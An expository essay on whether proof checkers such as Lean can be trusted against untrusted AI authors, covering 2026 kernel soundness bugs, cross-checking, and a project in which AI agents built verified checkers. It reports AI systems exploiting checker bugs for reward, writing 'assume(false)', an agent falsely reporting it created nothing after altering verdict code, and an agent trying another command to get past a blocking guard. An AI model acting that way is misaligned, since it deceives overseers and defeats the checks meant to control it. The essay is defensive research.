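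### The bugs found in 2026

In March, Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search several kernels for soundness bugs. He reported seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq, three in unofficial checkers for Lean and none in Lean's official kernel. Seven is a lot for Rocq, which has historically averaged one critical bug a year, according to *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024).

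Claude's failure to find faults in Lean is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because experts had given Claude better hints for Rocq. Between July and September, other people found at least five ways to get a false proof past the official version of Lean. Claude probably missed some of these faults, since it seems unlikely that they all entered the code after March.

Patrick Hulin found one of the five bugs with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) fixed it on 22 July. The kernel did not check for definitions containing variables that nothing had introduced. To exploit this, an attacker needed a metaprogram (code in a Lean file that runs while Lean processes the file) running in the same process as the kernel. The bug gave attackers little new ability, because such code could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways.

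Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof had no admitted gaps, and Lean accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later, according to skybrian's extracts from *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) came out the same day.

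A kernel has to check the type of every expression so that, for instance, nobody can use a number where the rules require a proof. In one complicated class of definitions, Lean's kernel skipped this check for some expressions. The developers traced the bug to a mistake in the code and found nothing wrong with Lean's theory.

Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), released on 14 September, closed three more routes to a proof of False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three after using the company's internal models to find them:

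- To save time, the kernel remembered which expressions it had already found equal. It stored them in a way that made its answer to one question depend on which questions had come before.
- The kernel sometimes has to ask whether an expression is a proposition. If it could not tell, it took the answer to be "no" when it should have rejected the expression.
- Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean programs run, counts how many references there are to each object. The count could overflow and start again from a low number, so that the runtime freed memory that was still in use.

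The first two faults were in the kernel, and Lean FRO had already fixed them in an August point release. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits using only the stored comparisons.

### Why an untrusted author makes these bugs worse

An honest user would rarely trigger any of these bugs by mistake. All three September faults require a deliberately constructed input. In the Collatz case, the proof used a metaprogram to send the bad expression straight to the kernel. This bypassed Lean's front end, which translates what people type into the kernel's language and would have caught the error.

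So years of trouble-free use by mathematicians are weak evidence of how a kernel will perform against a hostile author. Even if the kernel would accept only one false proof in a billion, a hostile author could succeed by submitting that one.

An AI could look for bugs in the proof checker without having hostile aims. AI companies can train models to write proofs by rewarding them whenever Lean accepts one. A proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a real proof, and for a hard enough theorem it may be much easier to find. Training then reinforces the behaviour that led to the exploit. The model may become better at finding bugs than at mathematics, and its developer may not notice, because the reward goes up either way.

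Max and Thomas, who work with formal methods, make this argument in *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* (2026). Max also raises the possibility that OpenAI's models found some of the reported bugs by cheating during training, rather than because someone asked them to look. Lean's release notes credit "AI adversarial testing", which suggests deliberate searches, but they do not give enough detail to settle the question.

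Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether such a cheat will fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and nobody finds the flaw for at least 48 hours. Thomas, who reviews metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, expects more soundness bugs and AI systems that exploit them, but he is betting that people will notice quickly. He argues that exploits tend to be brittle, so one that gets past the kernel will often fail some other check. For example, Lean reports an error if someone writes out the bad definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code.

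The Collatz case supports Thomas, since everyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat. But Kumar was not really trying to hide anything. He used the stunt to help launch a company whose work relies on Candle, a proof checker that he and others had proved correct. Thomas himself worries more about a small exploit inside a very large library. His defence also depends on experts becoming suspicious and investigating, which is unlikely for routine software proofs.

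### Checking an exported proof in isolation

The comparator tool carries out the procedure that Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* recommends for high-risk cases such as unaligned AI. The proof author's code runs only inside a sandbox, and the proof leaves the sandbox as an exported file of plain data, so the author loses the opportunity to tamper with the check by running code.

Without such precautions, an author can fool a user even if the kernel is flawless. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives the example of a two-line file that changes what the plus sign means and then proves "1 + 0 = 0". The statement is true under the new meaning, so the kernel correctly accepted it. The file passed the extra checks that Lean's official tools offered at the time, and Lean still printed the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0". Comparator would reject the theorem because its statement, with the altered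 plus sign, does not match the one in the user's file.

Comparator also protected its users from the bug that Hulin found, which only worked for code running alongside the kernel. It did not protect them from the Collatz bug, because the bad definition is exported as ordinary data and a kernel with the same gap accepts it again after the export. Lean FRO therefore advises people to run an external checker as well.

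These precautions slow checking down, and not everyone uses them. *AXLE* (2026) describes a cloud service that checks large numbers of Lean proofs. It compares each theorem with a separate formal statement and allows only Lean's standard axioms. For speed, it assumes that everything already loaded into Lean passed the normal checks, so it does not defend against a metaprogram that inserts unchecked definitions. According to *AXLE*, this is rarely an issue for typical AI-generated proofs. That may well be true, but a user who wants to control an untrusted AI also has to plan for the exceptions.

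### Do two kernels fail independently?

A user can give the same exported file to several kernels. Lean's official kernel is written in C++. The best-known alternatives are Chris Bailey's nanoda, written in Rust, and Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, written in Lean itself. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason for cross-checking, which is that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in another.

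How much this helps depends on how unlikely it is. Suppose that checkers A and B each wrongly accept one false proof in every 1,000. The chance that both accept the same one is:

P(both accept) = P(A accepts) × P(B accepts, given that A has accepted)

If the failures are independent, B is equally likely to fail whether or not A does. The last term is still 1/1,000, and both fail together once in a million cases. If B instead fails in a tenth of the cases where A fails, the last term is 1/10 and they fail together once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often. If B is a translation of A that reproduces all of its mistakes, the last term is 1 and the second check adds nothing.

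In 2026, the results were mixed:

| Fault in official Lean | Other checkers |
|---|---|
| Skipped type check (July) | lean4lean had the same bug. nanoda did not, but a week-old version accepted the Collatz proof because of a different bug. |
| Stored comparisons (September) | nanoda rejected both known exploits. |
| Unclear answer taken as "no" (September) | nanoda accepted the same false proof. lean4lean's code probably did not have the bug. |
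| Overflowing count (September) | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected. |

The checker lean4lean had the July bug because its code for that class of definitions is a port of the official kernel's. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* does not count it as a truly independent implementation. But nanoda, a separate implementation in another language, still accepted one of the false proofs that Selsam reported.

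One possible reason is that everyone who writes a Lean kernel has to work out the rules from much the same source. Thomas complains that Lean still lacks a complete mathematical specification of its theory, and that the rules are in effect "whatever the kernel accepts". An author who consults the official kernel about an obscure case can reproduce its mistake in the new kernel, even if the two share no code.

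The Collatz proof exposes another weakness in the calculation, because a single file exploited unrelated bugs in the official kernel and nanoda. The official kernel never checked a certain expression. Nanoda checked the expression but not a name inside it, so the proof used an expression that the old version of nanoda would accept.

A failure rate of one in 1,000 describes proofs that arrive more or less at random, which Kumar's did not. Against someone looking for bugs, the relevant number is the chance that they know a usable one in each checker. If that chance is one in five for each checker (an invented figure) and the two are independent, the chance that they know one in both is one in 25. Adding a third checker would lower it to one in 125, which is a useful improvement but nowhere near one in a million. The bugs also have to fit together in one file, which makes the attack harder,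 although Kumar's proof shows that it can be done.

Even these chances may not be independent, because the same AI can search every checker. Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project fixed it, only a week before the official bug became known. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that his model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests that models able to find such bugs had only just become available. If he is right, each new generation of models may find bugs in several checkers at about the same time.

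Users still gain from a second kernel if they keep it up to date. The July proof needed two bugs instead of one, and a current copy of nanoda would have stopped it. The number of kernels on Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests them, also grew from five in February to 36 by late November, counting variants, in languages that include Haskell, COBOL and TeX. Nine of the 36 accepted at least one of the site's 97 invalid proofs. An AI agent wrote one of those nine without human help. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but also reports that it wrongly accepted two proofs.

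### Checkers that come with their own proofs

Tests and adversarial searches can only remove bugs that somebody finds. con-leche (written in Lean) and con-ron (written in Rust) have correctness proofs that also cover logical mistakes nobody has thought of.

In the Arena, neither con-leche nor con-ron accepts any invalid proof. Each declines to judge three of the invalid proofs and six of the 150 valid ones. Con-leche checks Mathlib in about half the computing time that the official kernel needs, and con-ron in less than a third.

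This has taken Lean's community a long time. As recently as January 2026, *Lean4Lean* (2026) noted that nobody had yet formalised the proof that Lean's theory is sound. Carneiro also aims to verify lean4lean, but nested inductive types, the class of definitions behind the Collatz bug, were among the last parts missing. Sozeau and colleagues had already used Rocq to verify a type checker for Rocq's core theory.

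Anyone who proves a complete Lean checker correct still has to assume that Lean's theory is consistent, because of Gödel's theorem. *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, by Bresolin and Mamino, explains that Lean's theory is consistent exactly if the standard axioms of set theory remain consistent after one adds infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. This assumption goes somewhat beyond ordinary set theory, but it still seems a much smaller risk than a coding mistake.

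Verifying the checker is also somewhat circular, because another program has to check the proof that the checker is correct. If that program were Lean's official kernel and it had a soundness bug, the correctness proof could in principle be wrong. This is very unlikely to happen to an honest author, because the proof would have to contain exactly the type of mistake that the kernel fails to detect. Several kernels can also check the same proof. The Arena's valid tests include a 669-megabyte export from con-leche's own code, which both the official kernel and nanoda accept.

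The more practical limit is that such a proof is about the checker's source code, while the user relies on a running program.

### What lies beneath a kernel

A fault in the compiler, the runtime, a code library, the operating system or the processor can make a correct kernel give the wrong answer. The overflowing count that Selsam reported was one such fault. The kernel's rules were correct, but on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could corrupt the kernel's data so that it accepted a proof of False.

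People had already seen that Lean's runtime could contain serious memory errors. Earlier that year, ten AI agents had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, as a verified Lean program called lean-zip. They proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. By June, Lean FRO (2026) was presenting a version of the theorem that lets the user choose the size limit.

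*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that in April a Claude agent was asked to find faults in the program. The theorems and documentation were removed first, in case Claude gave up on learning that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of strange inputs to try to make it fail. After about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code.

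Claude did find a memory error in the Lean runtime, which lean-zip relies on. When a program asked for an enormous block of memory, the size calculation could overflow, and the runtime would reserve only about 23 bytes. The program could then write past the end of the block. The error affected every version of Lean up to that time. Claude also found that a misleading file header could crash lean-zip, because of a bug in a part of the program that the agents had never verified.

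The result is encouraging for verification itself, since an overnight attack on that scale found nothing wrong in the code that the proofs covered. But the post's claim that every Lean proof assumes the runtime is correct is slightly too strong. It holds for proofs checked only with the official kernel. Nanoda does not use Lean's runtime, so a user who also runs nanoda is protected from faults there. Con-leche is written in Lean and does need the runtime, and a proof about its source code cannot rule out a memory error in the runtime.

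A separate fault affected how Lean handles pieces of text. The security company Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 for code review. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with Lean's blue checkmarks beside it. The company stresses that this was not a soundness bug in the kernel, but anyone who relied on the checkmarks would have believed the proof. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the fault, and Lean's developers fixed it in 4.34.0.

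By default, the same release will not build with old versions of GMP, a third-party library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because bugs in those versions could in rare cases lead Lean to unsound results.

Max extends the worry to the hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads parts of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring parts flip, which can change data the program has no permission to touch. None of the bugs above depended on anything like this. Random hardware errors are easy to deal with, because the same error is unlikely to recur if the user repeats the check on another machine. A deliberate attack on the hardware would have to work on both machines, and against whatever kernel each one was running. Using different compilers helps in the same way, and one of the Arena's kernels is written in assembly language, so it doesn't need a compiler.

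### Is AI bug-finding making kernels safer?

There are good reasons to trust a proof checker's kernel. It is a small program, so it can only contain so many bugs, and each repair helps every later user. The developers have also added checks against undiscovered bugs. For example, Lean's kernel generates some rules for each new type that a user defines, and since September it has also checked the types of those rules. If a future bug produces a badly typed rule, this check should catch it.

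But kernels keep changing, and changes bring new bugs. The stored comparisons were meant to make Lean faster, and developers will keep trying to speed up checking as AI systems produce longer proofs. Repairs also help only the people who install them, as the week-old copy of nanoda showed, and they depend on somebody reporting the bug. Kumar, Hulin and Selsam all wanted Lean's developers to know, but an AI that discovers a bug while cheating has no reason to tell anyone.

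The number of reported bugs isn't enough to tell whether a kernel can be trusted, because it goes up both when kernels get worse and when people search harder. Letting stronger and stronger models search the same version of a kernel would be more informative. If each new bug takes much more computing time to find than the last, few easy ones remain. Researchers could also plant faults in a copy of the kernel and see what share the models find. A model that finds only half of the planted faults has probably missed some real ones too.

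Another method comes from biology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population by seeing how many animals they catch twice. Suppose two teams search a kernel for bugs separately. One finds six, the other finds five, and three bugs are on both lists. The estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. The teams have found eight different bugs, so about two remain. If only one bug had been on both lists, the estimate would be 30, with 20 still to find. Two teams that use the same AI model will tend to find the same bugs, which makes the estimate too low.

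The 2026 record doesn't support such an estimate. Hulin, Kumar and Selsam found five faults in Lean with no overlap, which would be a bad sign if they had all searched the same version. But the developers repaired the earlier faults quickly, so later searchers had less chance to find them again. The nanoda bug comes closest to having been found twice, since Chen reported it and Kumar's proof also used it, but it is weak evidence if Kumar's model had read Chen's report.

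A false proof that got through earlier can still be caught later, because anyone who kept the exported file can recheck it with the corrected kernel or with one written since. For a theorem, this is nearly as good as having had the better checker from the start. But if someone ran an untrusted AI's program because of the proof, the program may already have done its damage.

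## Can untrusted AI build the checkers?

Building and verifying a proof checker has usually taken experts years, and each kind of solver needs its own. AI agents could do the work much faster, but users would then rely on software from one untrusted author to judge the work of another. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, tried this in the project behind his November 2026 paper. AI agents wrote every theory, proof and line of code for a set of checkers. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. Almost all the agents used the same model, Claude Opus 5.5.

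### When a solver's "no" is wrong

Philipp wanted to stop relying on automated solvers such as z3, whose "unsatisfiable" answers Verus ordinarily accepts without a certificate. These answers are sometimes wrong, even on questions a person can settle in their head. For example, suppose B is a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0. The union of B with itself can have four members, because that union is just B, and B can be {0, 1, 2, 3}. But in every version Philipp tried, z3 reported that no such B exists.

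Verus never sends z3 questions about finite sets of this type, so this bug could not make it accept a faulty program. But researchers have found dozens of other soundness bugs in z3, and training can teach an AI to exploit them, as it can with bugs in Lean. In an earlier project called AlphaVerus, a model already learned a cruder trick. It wrote "assume(false)", which makes the verifier treat a falsehood as true and therefore accept any program. Developers can filter out such lines, but no filter on the program's text will catch a wrong answer from the solver.

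Philipp's agents also built checkers for clingo, an answer-set solver. Its user writes rules, and the solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy them without circular support. Security researchers have used such solvers to search for attacks on communication protocols. If no answer set exists, there is no attack up to some length. As with z3, the user has to trust clingo's result that there is no attack, or that a set of countermeasures is the cheapest possible.

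### Certificates that cover numbers and functions

The certificate for the four clauses in the first section needed only true-or-false reasoning. But z3 also reasons about numbers and functions, so the agents modified it to record those steps too.

The conditions a = b, "p(a) is true" and "p(b) is false" contradict each other, but a checker that handles only clauses treats them as three unrelated facts. The certificate therefore adds a clause that connects them: if a = b, then p(a) and p(b) have the same truth value. The checker confirms that this clause is an instance of a rule on its fixed list, and the contradiction then follows as it did for the four clauses.

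For inequalities, the certificate lists a multiplier for each condition. Suppose the conditions are 2x + y ≤ 5, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2, and the multipliers are 1, 2 and 1. The checker doubles the second condition and adds the third, which gives 2x + y ≥ 6 and contradicts the first. Finding the multipliers can be hard when there are thousands of conditions, but checking them is ordinary arithmetic. If z3 cannot justify a step, it marks the step as unjustified, and the checker rejects any certificate whose final contradiction depends on such a step.

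A certificate can also be valid but prove something about the wrong problem. Philipp found an example in Sundance, a new proof-producing solver that ignored commands to withdraw an assumption. If a user assumed x = 1, withdrew it and then assumed x = 2, Sundance reported a contradiction. One of Philipp's verified checkers correctly accepted the proof, because x cannot be both 1 and 2, but the user had only asked about x = 2. His checkers for z3 therefore read the original problem themselves and reject any certificate that uses an assumption not currently in force there.

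The same issue would come up with the solver in *LLM2SMT* (2026), which an AI agent wrote without any human-written code. When this solver reports that a problem has no solution, it produces a Lean proof of False with the problem's conditions declared as axioms. According to the paper, getting the proof output right was probably the hardest task of the project. Lean can confirm that the axioms contradict each other, but someone still has to check that they match the conditions in the user's problem.

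### How the project divides the work

For each certificate format, the agents first use Isabelle to define what the solver's claim means, write the checking rules, and prove that the claim is true whenever the rules accept a certificate. Isabelle then turns the rules into a program that Philipp calls the reference checker.

These generated programs can be slow, so other agents write a faster checker in Rust and use Verus to prove it correct against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle definitions. On the largest answer-set proof, the Rust checker was 30 to 45 times faster than the reference checker. Every format has both checkers except the one for bit-vectors (numbers with a fixed count of binary digits) and floating-point numbers, which has only the Isabelle version.

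Before anyone writes code against a specification, a person checks whether it matches what they intended, and reviewing agents search for counterexamples. The project then freezes the specification, and software blocks any edits to it by agents writing code. These agents may report that the specification is unworkable and give evidence, but they can't fix it themselves.

An agent's evidence about its own work does not count. A separate agent rebuilds everything from scratch and repeats the tests before the work is accepted. Each finished component comes with a "trust manifest", a list of everything a user must still trust. A tool compares this list with the shortcuts it finds in the code.

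In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), by contrast, one agent returns the program, specification, proof and tests together, and a person reviews the statement. This is simpler, but Philipp's earlier paper, *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), points out that an agent that writes both code and tests can build the same wrong assumption into both.

*LARK* (2026), a system for verifying AI-written programs for graphics processors, is stricter than Philipp's project in that each task fixes the theorem before the program exists. If an agent misunderstands the program, the proof fails, and the agent can't get a certificate for a different theorem instead. LARK can fix the theorem in advance because each task comes with a reference program that the new one has to match. Philipp's agents had no such reference for most of what they built, and had to write the specifications too.

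### Does the chain of checkers end anywhere?

The Rust checkers were verified with Verus, which relies on z3, one of the solvers the checkers are meant to check. So Philipp's agents collected every query Verus sent to z3 while verifying the checkers, and ran the certificates for z3's answers through the finished checkers.

With only the Rust checkers, this would be circular, because a checker with a bug could accept a faulty proof of its own correctness. The Isabelle checkers avoid this because their correctness proofs depend on Isabelle's kernel, not on Verus or z3. A certificate counts only if both checkers accept it, except for a few bit-vector queries, which go to the single Isabelle checker for that format.

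A correct answer from z3 doesn't show that a program is correct if Verus sent it the wrong query. Verus translates a program into queries in several stages, and the agents wrote a validator that repeats the last stage and compares the result with the query Verus sent. The earlier stages remain unchecked, and Philipp knows of three bugs there, each of which lets an ordinary program pass with a false claim. Verus turns the false claim into a query that has no counterexample, so the certificate is valid and the validator finds nothing wrong. These bugs do not undermine his own checkers, because a checker that doesn't depend on Verus also has to accept each certificate. Someone who used the project to certify their own Rust program would not have that additional check.

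So the chain of checkers ends in Isabelle's kernel, which people wrote long before AI agents could program. The agents used it to produce many new checkers, some very fast, for formats that Isabelle's users could not previously check this way. They could not have replaced the kernel with their own and asked users to trust the results, because the proof that the new kernel was correct would also need a checker.

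A user who doubts Isabelle's kernel still has some protection from the second checker, whose proof Verus checked separately. This protection is weaker than it sounds because the agents that wrote the Rust checkers read the Isabelle theories they were copying, and nearly all the agents used one model. Philipp says that by "independent" he means only that agents worked in separate contexts without seeing each other's output. He cites a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers working separately on the same specification often made mistakes that showed up on the same inputs. Two copies of one model could well share such mistakes more often.

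### What the checkers accepted and what they caught

Verus sent z3 3,726 queries for 20 crates (packages of Rust code), and the checkers certified every answer. Both checkers for z3's certificates accepted 3,710 of them, and the bit-vector checker certified the other 16. The validator approved the translation of all 3,726 queries.

The perfect score is less surprising given that 3,533 of the queries, or 95%, came from Philipp's own three Rust checkers. The other 193 came from 17 example crates, nine from his earlier tutorial and eight that an agent wrote to explore Verus's features before anyone designed the certificate format. The project's purpose was to certify its own checkers, and the result achieves that. As Philipp says, it does not show what share of other people's Verus code the checkers could certify. They handle only the features that the 20 crates needed, and report anything else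 as "not certified".

The answer-set tests were broader. The agents ran clingo 16,015 times on about 3,400 programs, with 100 combinations of options. In 322 runs, clingo produced no proof because the proof format did not support the options. Both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 (99.8%) of the other 15,693 runs. The same programs had served as the acceptance test during development, so the rate would probably be lower on new ones.

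All of this ran on one laptop that was also doing other work, so the timings are rough. Checking z3's certificates and the translation took about 22 minutes, slightly less than Verus had needed to verify the code. The Rust checker for true-or-false certificates was as fast as lrat-trim, an unverified checker designed for speed, and with eight threads it took 38% of lrat-trim's time. Users apparently don't have to give up speed to get a verified checker.

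Comparing these checkers with existing tools revealed soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers. For example, the proof checker drat-trim treated numbers with a leading zero as base eight, so it read −010 as −8. Given the conditions "fact 8 is true" and "fact 10 is false", with the second written as −010, it accepted a one-line proof that they contradict each other. A companion program accepted a final step with no hints, which is like accepting step 6 in the four-clause example without checking anything.

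Philipp reported most of the defects on 18 November. Within three days, the maintainers of clasp, the solver inside clingo, had fixed both of the defects reported to them, and the z3 maintainers had closed all three of their reports, two of them with a fix. Philipp's checkers rejected every bad certificate. This is a good result for verification, but it isn't a fair comparison of AI and human programmers, because the faulty proof checkers had no correctness proofs.

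### What the agents' own tests missed

To validate Verus's translation, the agents needed a mathematical description of the language that Verus uses just before it writes a query. It went through six reviews, four of which found faults serious enough to send it back. The agents' validator reported complete success in every round.

The fourth review produced a working exploit. The reviewer found a symbol that two trusted programs split up differently when reading the same text, which led the project to report a false claim as both validated and certified. Both programs now follow the same rules for splitting text, and the agents have compared them on two million random or deliberately altered inputs without finding a disagreement.

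There were other failures of the same type:

- An early version of a checker still passed verification after someone swapped its "accept" and "reject" endings, so that it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The correctness proof covered the decision but not the code that announced it.
- The agents' tests for the bit-vector parser missed 15 of 18 deliberate mistakes. Three of the 15 could have led to false results, including one that read "greater than" as "greater than or equal to". It took 101 new tests to catch all 18.
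- One comparison test passed because it had the wrong file names and compared nothing. The agent in charge of integration noticed this itself and reported it.

Philipp cannot tell whether any of this was gaming or honest error. The distinction makes little difference when deciding whether to accept a finished checker, because the project has to catch both. But it matters a great deal for predicting how well the reviews would work against a hostile AI. Reviewers found many honest mistakes, but those were not placed to avoid detection. An agent that wanted a flaw to survive would put it where reviewers from its own model family were least likely to look.

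### Attacks on the process around the checkers

Philipp also tested his defences, first by telling AI agents to use deception to get past the checks that control what enters the project. The agents' safety training made most of them refuse or stop, but one had already altered the code that prints a checker's verdict, and it claimed in its final report that it had created nothing. Because the agent had been told to deceive, its false report is weak evidence of how agents normally behave, but it is a good reason to inspect an agent's code and ignore its report.

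Philipp switched to a fixed list of planted defects. The checkers rejected all five false certificates, and the validator rejected all 39 attacks on the translation. The tools that protect the process did much worse, and 14 of the 17 planted defects aimed at them got through. Some changed a frozen specification or concealed a shortcut in a proof, in ways the tools did not recognise. Others were tests that could never fail, or code that misreported a checker's verdict. He also found that no rule required anyone to run the validator, which had run only because the agents had been told to run it.

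After repairs, none of the 17 got through. But the repairs targeted those 17, and Philipp says they don't show whether the tools would stop the next variant. The protections also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent determined to disable them probably could. Even an agent with no bad intentions tried to get around a guard that had blocked it from deleting some leftover work. It tried another command that the guard did not cover, and a separate permission system stopped it.

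Other projects rely on similar tools. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), which uses agents to prove that real-time systems meet their deadlines, has a script that searches their Rocq proofs for forbidden commands. Nobody has verified the script, and a bug in it could let an invalid proof through even if Rocq's kernel is sound. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) proposes replacing code review altogether with reading the specifications and running automated gates, such as one that looks for unproved assumptions. Philipp's evidence suggests that somebody should try to break those gates before a company depends on them.

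People who receive a finished checker can avoid some of these problems by rebuilding it on their own machine and rerunning the proofs with their own copy of the specification. It then no longer matters whether an agent tampered with the project's copy. Rebuilding does not help with code that no proof covers, such as the part that prints the verdict.

### How much is left to trust

Philipp publishes the size of the trusted code that belongs to the project itself:

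| Trusted code | Lines | Did a person review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications in Isabelle | 2,546 | Yes |
| Copies of the specifications for Verus | 2,538 | Yes |
| Parsers and drivers for the Isabelle checkers | 5,649 | No |
| Parser for the Rust checker of z3's certificates | 1,659 | No |
| Input and output code for the Rust checkers | 1,150 | No |
| Tools that protect the process | 1,357 | No |

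This comes to about 14,900 lines, against roughly 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust that the agents wrote for the project. A person reviewed about 5,100 of the 14,900. The 9,800 unread lines are the most worrying part, because a mistake in a parser can make a sound checker check the wrong problem. Philipp considers this acceptable only because each parser has a second implementation or systematic tests with deliberate mistakes. The total somewhat overstates the problem, since it counts whole files, including code whose output the checkers verify anyway.

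Users need to trust only the parts they use. Someone who only wants the Isabelle checker for true-or-false certificates depends on a 26-line specification and a parser and driver totaling 324 lines. The floating-point and bit-vector specification is 895 lines long.

The table leaves out a much larger amount of software from elsewhere, including Isabelle's kernel and code generator, the early stages of Verus, Verus's standard library and the compilers for both sets of checkers. The checkers could certify 95.9% of the proof obligations in Verus's library, and the user still relies on z3 for the other 87.

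Security researchers have long worried about compilers. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed how a tampered compiler could insert a backdoor into the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself, without leaving a trace in their source code. Philipp's two sets of checkers use different compilers, so a fault in one compiler would affect only one set. AI may also make verified compilers easier to produce. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that one expert directing a group of agents moved the core of CompCert, a verified compiler for the language C, from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The agents proved all 4,908 recorded obligations without adding axioms. As recently as February, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026) had presented a single large proof, written by AI with a user's guidance, as a step up in scale.

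*CompCert4Lean* then let GPT-6 Astra rewrite parts of the compiler to make its output faster. After 24 hours, the compiled test programs ran in 11.7% less time, and the proof that the compiler preserves a program's meaning still held. Because of that proof, people could let an untrusted AI edit this compiler unsupervised, which few would do with an ordinary one, provided that the theorem stayed the same and the definitions behind it were right. The port's workflow therefore included an audit of the translated definitions and theorem statements before most of the proof work began.

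How much of the specification people have to read depends on how a project is organised. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026) describes AI agents verifying a small operating system, with 1.6 million lines of Rocq so far. Most of the specifications are for internal functions, and users don't need to trust those specifications. If two of them conflict, the proof of the main theorem fails. People can concentrate on the main theorem and the definitions it uses, because no later proof will expose a mistake there.

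## Who makes sure the statement says what was meant?

Even a flawless proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. It receives only the formal statement and the proof, while the user's intention is in an email, a design document or somebody's head. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses 182 examples in which a short Dafny specification disagrees with the plain-English requirement, but Dafny still verifies the program. Because the examples were selected to pass, they don't give a failure rate. But all 182 come from 62 textbook programs, so such mismatches are evidently easy to produce.

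### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a user's specification for a sorting program requires only that the output b be in order, meaning that b[i] ≤ b[j] for any two positions i < j. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two positions to compare.

Each condition the user adds rules out some wrong programs. The table shows what a bad program could still return for the input [3, 1, 3].

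| Conditions on the output | A wrong output that meets them |
|---|---|
| It is in ascending order | [ ] |
| It also has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| It also contains exactly the values that occur in the input | [1, 1, 3] |
| It also contains each value the same number of times | None, since only [1, 3, 3] is left |

The user's specification now completely determines the output for a list of numbers, but for records, such as customers sorted by age, it still doesn't determine which of two 40-year-olds comes first.

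The specification also covers only the output. A program could satisfy it by trying every possible order of the list until it found the right one. A list of 20 different items has about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, so at a billion orders a second the search could take 77 years. Another program might use up the computer's memory, or sort the list correctly and send a copy to a stranger. An untrusted author could write a program that sorts quickly unless the list contains a particular number, and then hangs for a week. Users can also write formal conditions about time, memory and side effects, but somebody has to think of each one.

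### Statements that are true of nothing

A vacuous statement is true only because nothing can meet its conditions. "For every list whose length is both even and odd, the program returns the list in order" holds for any program.

Real cases are harder to spot. An early version of CombiBench, a collection of problems for testing AI provers, included a problem about the smallest period of a repeating word. To make N the smallest period, the formal version required that no smaller number be a period. But 0 counted as a period of every word, since shifting a word by zero places changes nothing. The conditions therefore contradicted each other, so anyone could prove the theorem without solving the problem.

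A program can often detect this. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) describes a method for comparing two versions of a program and includes an automatic "vacuity probe" to rule out contradictory conditions. One input that meets the conditions proves that they don't contradict each other. But if only the empty list meets them, the statement passes such a test and is still nearly useless.

### How often are formal statements wrong?

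*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems, including CombiBench. Automatic checkers raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the collections, which contain 10,318 problems in total. Many warnings concern Lean's arithmetic conventions. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula can look right but mean something else. In 398 cases, the checkers could certify a defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory conditions.

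The versions overlap and one problem can trigger several warnings, so these counts are not error rates. Half of the 398 cases come from a single collection whose files use axioms or unfinished proofs. In the largest collection, FormalMath, the checkers certified 141 defects in 5,560 problems, or about 2.5%. The true share of bad statements is probably higher, because these checkers cannot detect a statement that makes sense but differs in meaning from the original problem.

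An AI can exploit a weak statement without intending to deceive. A system called Aristotle solved a formal version of problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than what Erdős had meant, and nobody had noticed until the AI found a trivial proof. A search for any proof tends to find the easiest one, which often relies on a mistake in the statement.

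Sometimes an evaluation goes wrong even though the statement says what was meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that let a search command report success when no proof had passed the normal kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

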